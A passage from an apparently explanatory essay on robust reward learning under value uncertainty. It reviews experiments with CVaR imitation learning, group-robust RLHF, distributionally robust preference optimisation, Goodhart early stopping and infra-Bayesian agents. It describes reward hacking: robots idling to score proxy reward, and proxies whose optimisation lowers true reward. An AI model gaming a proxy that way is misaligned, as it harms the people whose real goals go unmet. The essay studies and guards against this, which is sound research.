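An agent can also fail by valuing the right things but weighing them wrongly. In another example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but weighs them differently. It may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues show that such weighting errors can reduce human value to that of the worst efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if improving one thing means making another worse.

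One suggested safeguard is to limit optimisation, for example with a quantiliser, which chooses at random from the options it ranks highest. With 20 on-off switches and a random choice from the top 1% of states, the agent would choose a single misjudged crash state about once in 10,500 times instead of every time.

These theorems prove that catastrophic functions exist, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues explain that estimating this likelihood would require a prior over the functions training might produce. A natural choice would favour simpler functions, but changing the computer language used to measure simplicity can make the probability of any particular function as large or small as one likes.

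### Evidence for a weight

A designer therefore can't determine C's weight from simplicity alone, or from the fact that C is possible. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises arguments that give a high-stakes hypothesis a nontrivial probability without substantial new evidence. The same objection applies to assigning a reassuringly low probability without evidence.

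One check is to consider the opposite hypothesis. If the designer has no more reason to think that changing someone's files would be disastrous than that leaving them alone would be, the two hypotheses deserve equal weight, and if the losses are also equal, their effects on the decision cancel. This is a good objection to a dogmatic prior, which could protect any routine equally well. It isn't a reason to dismiss C, because people are known to lose irreplaceable files when someone reorganises them, whereas asking permission seldom causes comparable harm.

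C is easier to assess if the designer divides it into steps and investigates each one separately. Suppose surveys show that 2% of users keep the only copy of something irreplaceable in the folders that the system would reorganise. In tests on copied folders, the plan deletes such a file once in 200 runs, and one deletion in ten is permanent. Multiplying these three rates gives 1 in 100,000, the weight in the stated prior. A few thousand surveys and tests could support this estimate, whereas observing the catastrophe directly might take hundreds of thousands of users.

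The multiplication is valid only if each rate applies to the users who reach that step. People with irreplaceable files may have older and messier folders than the test folders. If the plan deletes an irreplaceable file once in 20 runs on their folders, C's probability is 1 in 10,000, and asking has the lower average regret.

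## What robust methods have gained and cost in reward-learning experiments

A designer who can't settle whether C's probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 may accept a slightly worse average in return for protection. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far the average falls and how much harm the protection prevents. Researchers have measured both, mostly in small problems, and found that the loss ranges from nothing to almost half of the reward.

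### Average return against the worst few per cent

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from a probability distribution over reward functions and look for the policy that maximises

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

CVaR here applies to returns rather than losses, so higher is better. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian policy, and setting it to 0 makes only the worst cases count.

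In Brown and colleagues' first task, a factory decides when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a machine alone usually costs little but occasionally a great deal, and the possible damage grows as the machine gets older. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and looked at the worst 1%. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. As λ falls, it sometimes replaces parts, and with λ = 0 it always does so in the oldest machines. Accepting a slightly lower average return greatly improved results in the worst 1%.

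However, they scored each policy on the same distribution they had used to choose it. The trade-off is real if that distribution is right, but the experiment doesn't test what happens if it is wrong. Sampling can also miss a low-weight hypothesis like C. If its weight is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 2,000 reward functions has only about a 2% chance of including it. Otherwise, even the most cautious policy is chosen without considering it.

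The second task shows that the system's caution depends on how the designer scores it. A demonstrator crosses part of a grid using only white cells, so it is unclear how bad the red cells are. With λ = 1, the system takes a shortcut through red. With λ = 0, it avoids red completely if its score is its return relative to the demonstrator's, but it still crosses one red cell if its score is the return alone, because white cells might be bad too and the detour is longer.

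*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to robots that move continuously. One robot could drive through a grey region or go round it. Driving through had a 70% chance of a bonus of 40 or 50, a 20% chance of no effect, a 5% chance of a penalty of 40 and a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The average is a bonus of 5, so with a high λ the robot drove straight through. With a low λ it took the longer route. But at λ = 0 training became unstable, and the resulting policy had a lower average and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

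The researchers planted the penalty of 500 and gave it a weight of 5%. With a weight of 1 in 100,000, it would have changed the average over the worst 5% by only 0.1.

Javed and colleagues also had robots infer rewards from a person's preferences between demonstrations in a few pairs. The table compares their method with a policy that maximises the average reward under the same posterior.

| Task | Result | Average reward only | With CVaR |
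|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Collecting rubbish | Steps in forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reaching a target | Steps at target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reaching a target | Steps in uncertain area | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the rubbish task, robustness did not reduce performance. The average reward function gave about as much credit for staying in the permitted area as for collecting rubbish, so a robot could score well by idling there. Many individual reward functions in the posterior penalised idling, and a robot that also had to do well under those functions collected rubbish.

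The task in which an arm had to reach a target is closer to the file example, because the demonstrations never entered the uncertain area and so gave no information about it. But the area was good under some hypotheses in the posterior and bad under many others, so the warning was never rare. The results in that task also varied a lot between episodes.

Choosing λ is also a problem, because a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which value works best. Javed and colleagues used 0.8 for the rubbish task and 0.15 for the target task, and in the rubbish task they report the value that worked best.

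### Protecting groups of annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits a single reward function to everybody's judgements, so the majority's preferences can override the minority's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) showed this with simulated annotators from two groups. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

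Their method sorts annotators into groups according to their choices and fits a reward function to each group. It then repeatedly trains the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model, judging by each group's preferences. These are the average win rates over three pairs of groups:

| Training | First group | Second group |
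|---|---|---|
| Worst-served group first | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward function, groups 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward function, groups equal | 55.2% | 52.9% |

Compared with the second row, the minority gains about 12 points and the majority loses nothing. But Chakraborty and colleagues say their own method learned from users evenly divided between the groups, so the third row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gains about 4 points. A win rate based on 50 comparisons has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 4 could easily be due to chance, even averaged over three tests. A small loss for the first group could also go undetected.

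In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) applied their method to real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method belongs to a family that includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Their method gives each country a weight and raises it when the model predicts that country's answers badly. On Gemma-2B, a small open model, this improved accuracy for the country whose answers were predicted worst and narrowed the gap between countries. They say the method offers no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

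These two methods come fairly close to using a set of priors over values, because the worst weighting of the groups is the worst prior over two or five descriptions of what people want. But they give no protection to someone whose values match none of the groups. In the survey experiment, the prompt also identifies the group, so the model never has to act without being told whose values apply.

### Shifts in the preference data

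Most of the methods from 2025 and 2026 guard against changes in the data instead. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the usual approach of centring an ambiguity set on the observed preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu et al., 2025) lets the whole distribution of preference data shift. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the prompts and responses fixed, because developers largely control those, and varies only how likely people are to prefer one response to another.

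*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses the broadest of these sets. It lets three things vary, each within its own radius: the size of each group of users, the prompts within a group, and the preferences between two given responses. Jian and Yang report results better than or close to those of earlier robust methods across several kinds of shift. Their theoretical bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples from the smallest group, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples from that group.

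*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports what happens as the set grows. The set contains every distribution of training examples within a total variation distance ρ of the original. In practice, training gives extra weight to the comparisons in each batch that the reward model predicts worst. The researchers trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses.

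| ρ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

At the best radius, robust training raised the average by 0.6 points, which is no more than the measurement uncertainty. Accuracy rose more on reasoning but fell by 2.5 points on difficult chat, the category where the ordinary model was already weakest.

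At ρ = 0.4, the average was already 11 points below that of ordinary training. At ρ = 1, the set includes every possible weighting, so training can concentrate on the single comparison with the highest loss in each batch, which may be one that an annotator got wrong. At any radius, reweighting the examples can't add a preference that nobody in the data expressed.

### Stopping before the reward goes wrong

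In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) study a system trained on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They represent each reward function as a direction in space and assume that the true one belongs to the set of reward functions within an angle θ of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is zero, they rank every policy in the same order.

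The method measures how quickly the proxy reward rises as the system's behaviour changes, and stops training when this rate falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half the highest possible rate. Training past this point would lower the reward under at least one reward function in the set.

In 19% of about 30,000 tests on small simulated environments, ordinary training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Early stopping prevented all of these drops but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

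The method gives up a lot of reward because a single reward function in the set can end the training, even if most of the others would still have improved. In about four out of five tests, the true reward would not have fallen under ordinary training. The protection also depends on choosing θ correctly. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the true reward lies outside the chosen angle, the result can be as bad as with ordinary training.

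### Finding one maze in 100,000

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with a rare failure in their maze experiments. Adversaries picked mazes for a simulated mouse, and the most advanced stored high-regret mazes and edited them to make similar ones.

When this adversary could calculate the best possible score for each maze exactly, the mouse learned the right goal fairly reliably in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 would reveal that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Ordinary training needed between 1% and 10% of the mazes to be revealing, depending on the task. If the adversary's edits could create revealing mazes, the method could work even when the original mixture contained none.

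C's weight in the stated prior is also one in 100,000, so rarity alone doesn't defeat this kind of training. A simulator can produce enormous numbers of mazes, and the adversary keeps the few that matter. But when the system is unsure what the person wants, the adversary has to search over values instead of mazes, and it could find C only if someone had already described C or built a generator that could produce it.

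### An agent that prepares for a trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working infra-Bayesian agent. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. The 0.7 option also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000 in a risky world, but not in a safe one.

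The Bayesian agents in the table give the risky world a probability and choose the option with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for whichever world is worse, without giving the risky world a probability. The researchers ran both kinds of agent in worlds that were risky 99% of the time and in worlds that were risky 1% of the time. In the table, an agent with a wrong prior gave the risky world a probability of 1% when it should have been 99%.

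| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Bayesian, right prior | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Bayesian, wrong prior | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Mostly safe | Bayesian, right prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling with the wrong prior did almost as badly as the other Bayesian agent, with a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

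The infra-Bayesian agent has about 600 less regret than the Bayesian agent when the prior is badly wrong, and about 39 more when worlds are mostly safe and the Bayesian agent's prior reflects this. If we treat these medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent has lower expected regret when the chance of such a bad prior is above about 6%.

But a much smaller change to the prior could also have prevented most of the damage. The figures fit runs of 100 choices in which the trapped option has a 1% chance of catastrophe each time. Taking that option then loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, while taking the higher-reward option gains 0.4 in a safe one. Once a Bayesian agent knows which option has the higher reward, it will avoid that option if it gives the risky world a probability above 4%. The wrong prior assigned 1%. Raising that to 5% would have made the agent cautious without any new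 theory, though it would also have given up about as much reward in safe worlds as a robust agent does.

Another of their tests is less informative because its Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme pair of success rates. The first option succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%, and the rates may change unpredictably. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second, so it can fall short of the better option by at most 0.3 per round. A Bayesian agent that takes the first can fall short by 0.5. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also take the second option.

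### Ordering stock with little data

Dellaporta and colleagues tested their posterior-based ambiguity sets on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders perishable stock before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. They chose each order using 20 past observations of demand and tested it on 50 new ones. They repeated this 500 times for many sizes of ambiguity set, recording the average cost and how much it varied.

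The experiments compared the two new sets with an earlier robust method that finds a worst case for every hypothesis and then averages the results. When the methods calculated an order from only 25 or 100 simulated demands, the new sets often had a lower average cost and less variation. One of them kept this advantage when the seller's model of demand had the wrong shape. With 900 simulated demands, all the methods performed similarly in that case, which suggests that the new sets mainly save computation.

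This is useful for a seller with limited computing power, but it doesn't show how much performance is lost by using a robust method, because the main comparison is between robust methods. It also doesn't test uncertainty about values, because the costs of 3 and 8 are the closest thing to values in this problem and the seller knows them exactly.

### A harder test

In most of these experiments, the same researchers chose both the set and the change it had to withstand. For example, one method looked for two groups of annotators in data simulated from two groups, and the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses already included the trap. These are reasonable first tests, but they don't cover what a designer worries about most, which is values that nobody thought to include.

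In a better test, one team would fix the prior, the ambiguity set and settings such as λ, using only information that a real developer would have. A second team would then choose the simulated users without seeing those decisions. Some users would have values like C, to which the prior assigns very low probability, and others would have values that the prior excludes.

Researchers should compare the robust system with an ordinary Bayesian system that has the same data and can also ask questions, and with a Bayesian system whose prior puts slightly more weight on harm. Otherwise, as in the trap experiment, they may credit the robust method with caution that a small change to the prior would have produced.

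The researchers should report the failure rate for each rare type of user alongside the average regret for ordinary users, because a single combined score would depend on the disputed weights.

They could also report how much other users lose for each catastrophe prevented. In the act-or-ask example, suppose 100,000 users hold values in the proportions given by the stated prior. Always asking, instead of always acting, saves one person from a catastrophe, but the users without C's values lose the equivalent of 45,000 short delays in total. If C is ten times as common, the loss falls to about 4,500 delays per catastrophe prevented. Someone who disagrees with the table's value of 10,000 delays for a catastrophe could then use the same results to decide for themselves.
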